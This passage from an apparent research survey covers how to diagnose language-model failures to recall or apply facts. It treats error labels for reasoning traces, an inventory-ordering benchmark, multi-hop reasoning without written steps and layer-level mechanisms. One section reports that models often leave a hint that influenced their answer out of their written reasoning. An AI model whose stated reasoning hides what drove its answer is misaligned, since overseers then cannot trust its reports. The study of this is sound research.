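| Fact absent | "It starts at 20 °C and warms by 2 degrees a minute, so it boils after 40 minutes." | 40 | In-problem recall failure |
| Fact wrong | "Ethanol boils at 100 °C. 100 − 20 = 80, and 80 ÷ 2 = 40." | 40 | In-problem recall failure |
| Fact misused | "Ethanol boils at 78 °C, and 78 ÷ 2 = 39." | 39 | Application failure |
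| Fact ignored | "Ethanol boils at 78 °C. To reach 100 °C, the liquid must warm by 80 degrees, which takes 40 minutes." | 40 | Application failure |

The last column applies only if the model has passed the recall check. Otherwise, when a fact is absent or wrong in the reasoning, the model may lack that fact altogether. KLEAR's error labels have the same ambiguity.

The reader should quote the line that supports each label. If the model corrects itself, the reader should label the last figure it used. Some traces need two labels, such as "Ethanol boils at 100 °C, and 100 ÷ 2 = 50", which contains both a wrong fact and a missing subtraction.

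Allowing only one label per answer can distort the totals. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for several kinds of error in 1,546 wrong answers to math problems. Half of the answers showed evidence of more than one kind, but a program gave each answer only the first label that fit. One label covered answers in which the model noticed a required detail and then dropped or misused it. Its share of the errors ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending only on the order in which the program tried the labels.

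### Correct steps that the model did not choose

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most of them based on US clinical guidelines. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. The researchers call this a "knowledge-to-action gap" and conclude that these were failures of decision, not of knowledge.

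A program produced this count by flagging each item where the reasoning contained the correct step but the answer was not fully correct, so partly correct answers count towards the gap. The program scores final recommendations by how many words they share with the guideline's wording. If it searched the reasoning in a similar way, it would also have flagged items where the model considered the correct step and rejected it. Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the program's scores for answers and agreed with 93.1% of them, but they did not check whether it had correctly detected steps in the reasoning.

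Even a genuine mention is weak evidence that the model knew the step was right. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap often appeared when a guideline allowed two or three treatments and the model listed them all without choosing one. A model that writes "ethanol boils at 78 °C or 100 °C" has mentioned the right figure without showing that it knows which is right. The most cautious models had some of the largest gaps, which fits this explanation. Some of that caution may have been correct, because Zhang and colleagues also say that items with several permitted options require the model to ask for more information before acting.

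The percentages are also shares of all items, so they don't show how often a model that mentions the right step goes on to choose it. A better count would include only steps the model endorses in its reasoning. It would also record how often the model endorses a plausible wrong step, since a model that endorses every step will always endorse the right one.

### Separating bad inferences from bad decisions

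*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) has models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six conditions, such as port congestion and supplier reliability, change without being shown to the model. Before it can act, the model has to work out what is happening from weekly reports of things like how long ships are waiting to dock, and it must write down its view each week. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes at least three weeks, flying it in costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

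The researchers compared each model with two automatic policies. One restocks to a fixed level every week and ignores the warning signs. The other, the reference policy, sees the same reports as the model. It uses them to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The skill score is

skill = (simple policy's cost − model's cost) / (simple policy's cost − reference policy's cost).

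In one episode, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple policy, Claude saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

This comparison would be harder to interpret if the reference policy had privileged information. Suppose a policy that had access to the true state of the port spent only $6,000. Claude spent $2,539 more, but $932 of that difference would be due to information Claude never had. Claude spent $1,607 more than a policy given the same reports.

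That $1,607 could still come from misreading the reports or from ordering badly. To tell these apart, the researchers had another model, gpt-5-mini, read each week's written explanation and list the problems it named. They then compared the lists with the true conditions. These are the results over 50 episodes per model:

| Model | Problems named | Skill | Weeks with a shortage, problem named | Weeks with a shortage, problem not named |
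|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

(The last two columns cover only weeks when something was actually wrong.)

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than the policy that ignored every warning sign. In episodes that combined long port congestion with rising demand, models ran short in 34–43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem.

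The shortage rates don't measure how often models failed to act. Models ran short more often when they had named the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And a model can avoid shortages by overspending, as DeepSeek did when it ordered 80 units in response to a two-week canal closure, though 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

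Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures lie mainly in acting, not in inferring what is wrong. The similar detection rates support this, but naming a problem is only part of understanding it. A model that names port congestion but wrongly predicts that it will clear next week has made an inference error, yet the grader would still give it credit. The reference policy also has the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a verbal description. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from poor forecasts.

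### Does the text show what led to the answer?

A trace can mislead because the model may use a fact without writing it down, or write down a fact that has no effect on its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) addresses these problems with two requirements. Reasoning is complete if it includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer.

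Models fairly often leave information they used out of their written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6% of cases, depending on which of three methods was used to judge the same text. The rate may be different for ordinary facts, such as a boiling point. But if a trace goes straight from "20 °C" to "58 degrees to go", the model has clearly used 78 without stating it, so "fact absent" does not always mean that the model failed to recall the fact.

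Omissions matter less when the facts come from a searchable store, because the tester can see exactly what the model received. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested GPT-5-mini on questions about long conversations, using several ways of storing and searching its notes. The search failed to supply enough information for 11–46% of the questions. In another 4–8%, it supplied at least one relevant note and the model still answered wrongly. (One relevant note may not be enough to answer the question, so some of these may be search failures too.)

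Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written steps affect the answer by putting errors into reasoning that had led to correct answers. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. On easy problems, a false statement in the reasoning often has no effect on the answer.

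von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tried similar changes on nine models trained to reason. After the researchers inserted a false mathematical fact, most of the models still reached the right answer on nearly every problem, often after writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right."

Both studies used only problems that the models had already solved, with errors written by someone else. A model that states a false boiling point on its own may be much less likely to correct it, because whatever produced the error is still there. So a false figure in the trace is still the most likely cause of a wrong answer that matches it.

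Readers also struggle to tell which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's effect by having the model continue 50 times from that point. In one trace, the model mentioned a possible error in two steps that looked equally important. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

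The researchers then trained other models to find the steps with large effects. Among the 0.5% of steps these models rated most important, 55–60% of those in wrong answers did have large effects, compared with only 8–16% of those in correct answers. This is somewhat reassuring, because testers mostly read wrong answers. However, Du and colleagues note that wrong answers are often determined only at the final line, which is an easy place to guess. The earlier lines may then contain no error for a reader to find.

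People did worse in a test reported in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025). Eighty people saw a sentence from a model's reasoning and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weak evidence about how well people find errors, because the models had solved all the problems and participants were judging only what affected the model's later reasoning. In one example, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed a sentence a few lines later, but a reader looking for a wrong boiling point could safely ignore the removed sentence.

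### Do readers agree?

Beesetty had native speakers of 11 languages read 179 of the math answers and compared their judgments with Claude Sonnet 5's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.93 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.09 for whether the model that wrote it had noticed a detail and then dropped or misused it. The second judgment is close to the labels "fact misused" and "fact ignored" in the ethanol scheme.

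Differences in instructions caused most of the disagreement between Claude and the human readers. Two people who read the same answers agreed fairly well (0.66). When Claude received the same definition, example and question as the people, its agreement with the second group of readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Faulty translations caused some of the remaining disagreement. A few Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a clause that the answer key relied on, and Claude often counted the resulting errors as reasoning failures.

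*AlphaDiana* (2026) uses 17 error codes. Two human readers agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. Most codes don't apply to most traces, so readers can agree often just by leaving them blank. GPT-5.6 agreed with the human readers slightly better than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.54.

Jia and Mu also found that a judge's labels depend on its instructions. When they asked a model whether the reasoning had silently passed over the inserted error or openly corrected it, the share labeled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. A judge's notes can also mislead it, as when GPT-5.4 enforced a constraint that the question had removed. A tester who uses a model as the reader should therefore give the model and two people the same instructions, have all three label the same sample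 of traces, and report kappa for each label.

### Testing the labels

Readers can agree on the cause of an error and still be wrong, so the tester should check whether their labels predict how changing the prompt affects the answers. Suppose a reader labels 60 of the 103 wrong answers from the earlier example "fact absent" or "fact wrong" and the other 43 "fact misused" or "fact ignored". If the labels are right, adding the fact to the prompt should correct many of the 60 and few of the 43.

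If the fact repairs 41 answers, 35 from the first group and 6 from the second, the repair rates are 58% and 14%, and the labels reflect a real difference between the groups. If the split is instead 24 and 17, both rates are about 40%, and the labels are almost useless for predicting which errors the fact will repair.

The tester can also correct a false figure in a single trace and have the model continue from the edited line. This supplies the correct fact, as the fact-stated-first condition does, but without starting a fresh conversation. Having the model also continue several times from the original line shows how often the answer changes without the correction.

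One of the STOCKTAKE traces shows why such checks are useful. In week 22 of an episode with a congested port, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left but ordered nothing, writing that 104 units were already in transit. Because it had named the congestion, this looks like a failure to act on a correct belief, but it may also have expected those units to arrive sooner than they could. A tester could rerun that week with an added line saying that the port will hold all arrivals until week 25. If Claude then ordered some stock by air, the original error was probably a bad forecast. If it still ordered nothing, the evidence for a failure to act would be much stronger.

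## Why stored facts fail to combine without written reasoning

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed the film and that he was born in 1946. If a model first writes "the director was Steven Spielberg", it then only has to recall Spielberg's birth year. When it must answer immediately, it has to find both the name and the birth year internally.

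Testers turn off written reasoning to find out whether a model can combine facts that it has already recalled correctly in a separate check. The results are of little use for judging how well a model does when it can reason in writing, but they help explain why a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them.

### Chains from memory and from the prompt

ImplicitHop takes its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Detkov and colleagues chose 30 relations that have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They linked facts about popular subjects into chains of one to six hops, with 200 chains of each length. To limit shortcuts, they dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent subjects, or in which one subject's name gave away a later one.

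The experiment tested chains from memory and chains stated in the prompt under invented names. It also included a combined condition, in which the prompt states the facts under their real names, among sixteen real decoy chains, so the model can use both the prompt and its memory.

At two hops, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models scored 100% from the prompt and 37–64% from memory. At three hops, they still scored at least 94% from the prompt. From four hops on, none scored more than 12% from memory, while Kimi scored 81% from the prompt at four hops and 58% at five. At six hops, the three models scored 2–6% from memory, 4–29% from the prompt and 36–71% with both.

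Missing facts can't explain the low scores from memory, because the test included only chains whose every fact the model could state. Unreliable recall could explain part of them, but it would produce scores of 37% at two hops or 12% at four only if the model recalled each fact about 60% of the time. That rate seems too low for facts about popular subjects that the model has just stated correctly. A rate of 80% would be enough to produce the best two-hop score, 64%, so unreliable recall is harder to rule out for that result.

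A general inability to chain facts can't explain the two-hop failures either, because the same models made no mistakes when the facts were in the prompt. But this ability is limited. In ImplicitHop's other test, the prompt lists the links in a random network of 50–60 points, and the model has to name a point exactly two links from a given start. The three models named a direct neighbor 99–100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9–40% of the time. These links have no labels such as "director" to follow, and the model also has to rule out direct neighbors. The perfect scores show that models can do the easier task of following a short labeled chain in a prompt.

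Comparing answers from memory with answers from facts in the prompt does not show which step failed. A model that gets the *Jaws* question wrong might not have recalled Spielberg, or it might have recalled him and then failed to find his birth year. The prompt also makes the task easier in a way that has little to do with storage. It puts Spielberg's name right beside his birth year, so the model can match one piece of text to another. When the model answers from memory, it has to use a name that appears nowhere in the text.

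The high scores in the combined condition also call for some caution, because real names carry clues that invented ones do not. For example, a chain that starts with a French film is more likely to end in France than in Japan. The researchers removed chains with direct links between distant subjects, but weaker associations like this one could still help a model choose the right chain among the decoys.

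### Larger and newer models

All the models in ImplicitHop are open, although the largest has 2.8 trillion parameters. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested closed models in January 2026. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Greenblatt chose kinds of question with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

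Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the direct questions about the single facts. With written reasoning, it also answered 96.8% of the combined questions. Without it, models did much worse:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Like the repeated "Let me think." in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, it gives the model more computation before it answers but no new information. GPT-4, a much older model, got only 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

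Gemini 3 Pro's figures are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt prompted it to answer immediately and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may have gone unreported, but Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores.

Scores also depend heavily on which facts a test uses. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Yang and colleagues found an even larger difference on their shortcut-free questions. Models combined facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but about 5% when it was a year. A model's "two-hop accuracy" therefore means little without a description of the questions.

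Newer models do better. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, though still bad at some. The post's examples were picked to be instructive, and Sol does badly on all of them, so they don't give a failure rate. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a broader ability, using 43 benchmarks in subjects such as math, coding and general knowledge. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and that length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. ImplicitHop's figures are therefore probably too low for the best models of late 2026, but these models still sometimes fail to combine facts without written reasoning.

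### What the training data has to contain

Researchers usually can't tell whether a commercial model's training data already combined the facts in a question. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives six details, such as a birthday and a university, and names one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

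After training on the biographies alone, a model could answer 97% of the direct questions but only about 1% of the two-hop ones. The researchers then added texts that combined two facts for some of the people. They fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of this group and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it answered up to 76% of the two-hop questions correctly. For people who had never appeared in a combined text, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% in every version of the experiment. In one version with a Llama-style model, accuracy for these people was 99% on direct questions and 1% on two-hop ones.

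Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about someone only if its pretraining included combined facts about that person. Their results support this for models of this size, but the 76% may not reflect much combining. The texts that helped gave details such as a friend's birthday without naming the friend, so the model could have stored "the birthday of Zinedine's friend" as a single fact. The researchers suggest that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1% even for the exposed group, which also suggests that the model didn't learn a general method.

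Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a related pattern in larger models, including GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models failed to combine two of them, but could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. The models would have seen the pretrained fact in many contexts, perhaps including some that combined it with other facts, but fine-tuning did not present the invented facts in this way.

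Small models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. The test prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more, each born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models, scored about 50%, and every other model stayed within 5 points of guessing. All of the models could find a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

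ImplicitHop's models had no trouble chaining two facts given in the prompt, but they are generally much larger and have had further training. The ability to chain facts in a prompt therefore seems to emerge fairly late, and the ability to chain them from memory even later. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training data well before training reaches one trillion tokens, although the study did not test whether this works.

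### Finding the name too late

A transformer processes text through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every word in the text, called the word's *representation*, and passes it to the layer above. The top layer's output determines the next word. Within one pass, information only moves up the stack, so a layer can't use a fact that the model finds in a higher layer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this order in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities and on two-hop questions that used 95% of those facts (the practiced facts). The other 5%, the unpracticed facts, appeared in training only on their own.

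The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts were practiced. With more training, it also improved on questions where an unpracticed fact came first and a practiced one second. But when the second fact was unpracticed, it never did much better than chance, even though it could state that fact by itself.

In the researchers' explanation, when a model is asked directly when Spielberg was born, its lower layers can look up 1946 because his name is in the question, and its upper layers only have to turn that into an answer. When the question instead mentions "the director of *Jaws*", the lower layers have to identify Spielberg first, which leaves the upper layers to look up his birth year. The upper layers won't have learned to do this if training has only ever used that fact in direct questions.

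Zhang and colleagues tested each part of this explanation. To check that the lower layers find the intermediate entity, they used *patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state while it runs. In a two-hop question, they replaced the intermediate entity's representation at layer 5 with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. This is like replacing the representation of Spielberg from "the director of *Jaws*" with the one from "the director of *E.T.*" If the model still answers 1946, the two representations are interchangeable.

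Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. It began to work around the time the model started answering new two-hop questions, first with representations from practiced facts and later with those from unpracticed ones. Replacing the representation with random noise made the model fail, which confirms that the answer depended on the representation. The lower layers were therefore producing usable representations, even for unpracticed facts.

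To see what the upper layers do, the researchers tried to predict the final layer's output from layer 5 with a simple linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for direct questions, so the upper layers were doing little more than converting an answer already present at layer 5. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers still had to combine information.

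The researchers got better evidence by changing the supposed cause. They gave the upper layers extra training on the unpracticed facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had been getting wrong, although the extra training included no two-hop questions.

### Running the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues also tried a *looped* design, which passes the text through the same four layers twice. The layers that find Spielberg on the first pass can look up his birth year on the second. Because the same layers must process both ordinary words and their own earlier output, training pushes the two into a similar form. The similarity between the representation of an intermediate entity and the one formed from the entity's name was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model, where 1 is a perfect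 match.

The looped models did much better on questions whose second fact was unpracticed. The table includes tests on facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language.

| Looped model and data | Both facts practiced | Only the second practiced | Only the first practiced | Neither practiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, made-up facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, made-up facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
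| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

However, looping isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested looped models on questions whose intermediate entity had never been an intermediate in any training question. Neither a plain looped model nor a standard eight-layer model got more than 1.2% of them right.

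This test was harder in two ways. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 95% of the facts were practiced and each entity had twenty facts, so nearly every entity had served as an intermediate with some other fact. Their training set also had about seven two-hop questions for every practiced fact, while Zhang and Chen's main set had two for each fact in its practiced group. Zhang and Chen note that a looped model can succeed when trained on many more two-hop examples.

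The looped model Baton takes its top prediction for the intermediate entity after the first pass and converts it into the form of an ordinary input word. The second pass can then process that entity, such as "Spielberg", much as if it had appeared in the question. Written reasoning has a similar effect, because a name the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer as text.

Baton is designed to combine facts, and when the researchers trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions got 98–100% of the new questions right. But real language models learn to predict every word, and the best version did worse when trained that way. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. As accuracy fell, the model could still recall both facts but got worse at combining them, with the errors arising in the second hop.

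Experiments on these models show that a mismatch between layers can stop a model from combining facts it has stored. But the models are tiny by current standards, and their training data is far simpler than ordinary text, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall in DeepSeek or Gemini has this cause.

### Facts that stay in the wrong layers

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for a similar problem in ordinary pretrained models. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly hadn't known. For example, two of the facts were that embryos express a protein called IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this protein. The question that combines them is which drug targets the proteins that embryos express.

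After fine-tuning, the models answered 97–100% of the direct questions but only 5–18% of the combined ones. The researchers call this shortfall the *Knowing–Using Gap*. The gap also includes a delay, because a model that does learn to use a fact has usually memorized it much earlier.

The researchers developed *self-patching* to find out where the facts were. They run the combined question, copy the representation of "embryo" from one layer, insert it at another, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The copy comes from the model's own processing of the same question, so it adds no outside information. If the answer becomes correct, the model already had the information it needed, but in a layer where its reasoning did not use it.

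The researchers tried every pair of layers after each round of training. Before the model had memorized the facts, copying rarely helped. Once it had, copying between certain layers produced the right answer, although the model still failed without it. In successful cases, the range of useful layers grew with further training until the model no longer needed the copying. In failed cases, the range stopped growing too soon, probably because the model was already answering the direct questions correctly and training had almost no errors left to correct. The most useful copies came from early or late layers and went into middle ones, where the researchers think the model combines the facts.

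The table shows the biomedical results for the Qwen models, with two controls.

| Model | Direct questions | Combined questions | With written reasoning | Copy from an unrelated fact | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Across all six models and both subjects, self-patching made accuracy on combined questions 2.2 to 6.2 times higher. Copying a representation from an unrelated fact also helped a little, so some of the improvement comes just from disturbing the network, but most of it seems to depend on the right content.

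These results are upper bounds because they use the layers that worked best, and finding those layers requires knowing the right answers. Even so, about half of the combined questions in the table stayed wrong, and with self-patching the models reached only 18–31% on the academic facts. Having the facts in the wrong layers therefore explains some of the failures but probably not all of them.

The table also doesn't show that self-patching beats written reasoning in general, because fine-tuning on short answers may have made these models worse at reasoning in writing. On another task, where the model had to find an answer shared by two facts, asking for written reasoning cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77.4% to 39.8%.

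Dai and colleagues then used the finding to design a fine-tuning method that pushes the middle layer's representation of an entity to resemble the one in a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on combined questions for two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth for two Llama models, without harming recall of the single facts. The training included no combined questions, so the improvement is good evidence that the location of the facts matters. But the scores in the table are so low that doubling them would still leave most combined questions wrong.

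In both explanations, the facts are stored but the model fails to combine them because of how information moves between layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to upper layers that can't look up facts, while Dai and colleagues attribute it to middle layers that don't receive what other layers hold. They studied such different models and training that both explanations could be right.

### Are recall and application still separate stages?

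Recall and application are easy to tell apart in the ethanol problem because the question names ethanol, the model recalls 78 °C, and the rest is arithmetic. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports evidence for this division inside DeepSeek V3 on a similar task. When the model gave the wrong sum for two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, both numbers were generally still readable in its internal state, but their sum was not.

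The distinction is less clear for the *Jaws* question. Suppose a model identifies Spielberg internally but doesn't retrieve his birth year. It can state the year when asked directly, so this is an in-problem recall failure. But it has also failed to use the fact that Spielberg directed *Jaws*, which looks like an application failure. Both labels describe the same event, because using that fact here means recalling Spielberg's birth year.

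Greenblatt's results suggest that recalling a fact is especially hard when the model must start from a number it has worked out internally but not written down. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When it asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The harder question adds only one step, recalling an element from its atomic number, which is easy when the number is in the text.

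Some everyday problems have the same structure. To answer the La Paz pasta question without written reasoning, a model may have to recall the city's altitude, then use it to get the boiling point of water there. The model could fail even if it knows both facts and would use the boiling point correctly after retrieving it.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that recall and reasoning rely on partly separate components. When they disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B most active in recall, accuracy on recall questions fell by 15% while accuracy on reasoning questions hardly changed. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14%, with little effect on recall.

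This is weak evidence. The study used only 30 questions of each type, so a fall of 15% is four or five questions. The summary describes a pattern across three families of models, but the experiments used just one. According to the summary, early and middle layers support recall and deeper ones support reasoning, yet two of the three layers consistently linked to reasoning are layers 1 and 2. Some of the reasoning questions were translation puzzles in little-known languages, which differ from "What is the capital of France?" in much more than the need to reason. Another states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory.

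A tester can learn more about a two-hop failure by supplying one fact at a time, while still not allowing written reasoning. ImplicitHop supplied either all the facts or none.

| Text added to the *Jaws* question | What it suggests if the answer becomes correct |
|---|---|
| "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*" | The model can recall the birth year once the name is in the text |
| The birth years of twenty directors, including Spielberg | The model had found Spielberg internally but could not recall his birth year from there |

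If only the director's name helps, the model probably failed to recall Spielberg, though it may also have trouble matching a name it hasn't written out to a list. The list also makes guessing easier, so the tester should keep the list but ask about "a film director" instead of "the director of *Jaws*" and see how often the model still picks 1946.

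## A diagnosis worked through with numbers

This example uses invented counts. A tester takes the boiling points of 200 liquids and writes one applied problem for each, similar to the ethanol problem. The model always answers without written reasoning.

The model passes the recall check for 180 of the 200 liquids. For 12 of the other 20, it can complete an encyclopedia entry with the right figure, and for the last 8 it fails every test. It then gets 54 of the 180 applied problems wrong, a conditional failure rate of 30%. If one pass in 30 is a guess, as in the earlier estimate, the model lacks about six of the 180 facts, which could account for up to six of the errors.

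The tester reruns all 180 problems in new conversations, under three conditions. One adds an irrelevant statement ("The container is blue"), one tells the model to state the liquid's boiling point before answering, and one supplies the boiling point.

| Condition | Errors repaired (of 54) | New errors (of 126) | Total wrong (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | – | – | 54 |
| Irrelevant statement | 5 | 6 | 55 |
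| Fact stated first | 24 | 5 | 35 |
| Fact supplied | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The supplied fact repaired 30 errors and the irrelevant statement repaired 5, so rerunning alone would not explain about 25 of the repairs. The other 24 answers stayed wrong even with the boiling point in the prompt, which makes them candidates for application failure. The model's own statement repaired 24 of the same 30 errors and no others, and the remaining 6 were repaired only with the tester's wording.

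### Why the correct answers need rerunning too

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on any try. The chance that it fails and then succeeds is (1 − *p*) × *p*, the same as the chance that it succeeds and then fails, *p* × (1 − *p*). So if a change to the prompt has no effect, repairs and new errors should be about equally common, however hard the problems are. Twenty problems that the model solves half the time would produce about 5 of each, close to the 5 and 6 in the first rerun.

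Counting only the 5 repairs would make the irrelevant statement appear to help, although the model did slightly worse with it.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 math problems twice, with the model set to always pick the most likely next token. Six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Much of this came from how the software handles many requests at once. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. Some systems are steadier. Two identical runs of one model on *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark about Australian clinical policy, agreed on 276 of 284 answers.

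The model can get worse overall even when repairs outnumber these chance changes. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording English multiple-choice questions turned 102 wrong answers right and 149 right answers wrong. Rerunning only the questions first answered wrong would have made the rewording look like a successful repair.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) retested small models only on problems they had failed. The models saw the correct answer to each problem, wrote themselves a hint and tried again, which raised average accuracy by 4.4%. Accuracy couldn't fall because correct answers weren't retested, so some of the gain probably came from the second try itself.

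*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) shows how much a second try can achieve. A small model solved a math problem 27.7% of the time when it started again from the problem alone, but only 15.5% of the time after reading four wrong solutions, so the 15.5% is not evidence that the wrong solutions helped. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, by 16.4 points compared with a fresh start. Adding an irrelevant statement is therefore not quite the same control as a plain rerun. One sentence about a blue container should do much less harm than pages of unrelated mathematics, but a tester who can run both controls should do so.

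After rerunning all 180 problems, the tester can apply a *sign test*, which counts only the answers that changed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) uses this test because even the same model with the same random seeds changes some of its answers. Here 33 answers changed when the tester supplied the fact, and 30 of them became correct. If the fact had no effect, each change would be equally likely to make an answer correct or incorrect, and the chance of 30 or more becoming correct would be under one in a million.

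### From patterns to diagnoses

The totals describe the whole set of problems, so to diagnose a single error, the tester compares that problem's results across all the conditions. The first two rows of this table count facts that failed the recall check, whether or not the model solved the original problem. Every other row starts from a wrong answer to the original problem.

| Direct question | Irrelevant statement | Fact stated first | Fact supplied | Diagnosis | Number |
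|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the model can't complete the source text | any | any | any | Missing fact | 8 |
| Wrong, but the model can complete the source text | any | any | any | Direct recall failure | 12 |
| Right | wrong | right | right | In-problem recall failure | 20 |
| Right | wrong | wrong, after stating a wrong figure | right | In-problem recall failure that the request did not repair | 4 |
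| Right | wrong | wrong | wrong | Application failure | 23 |
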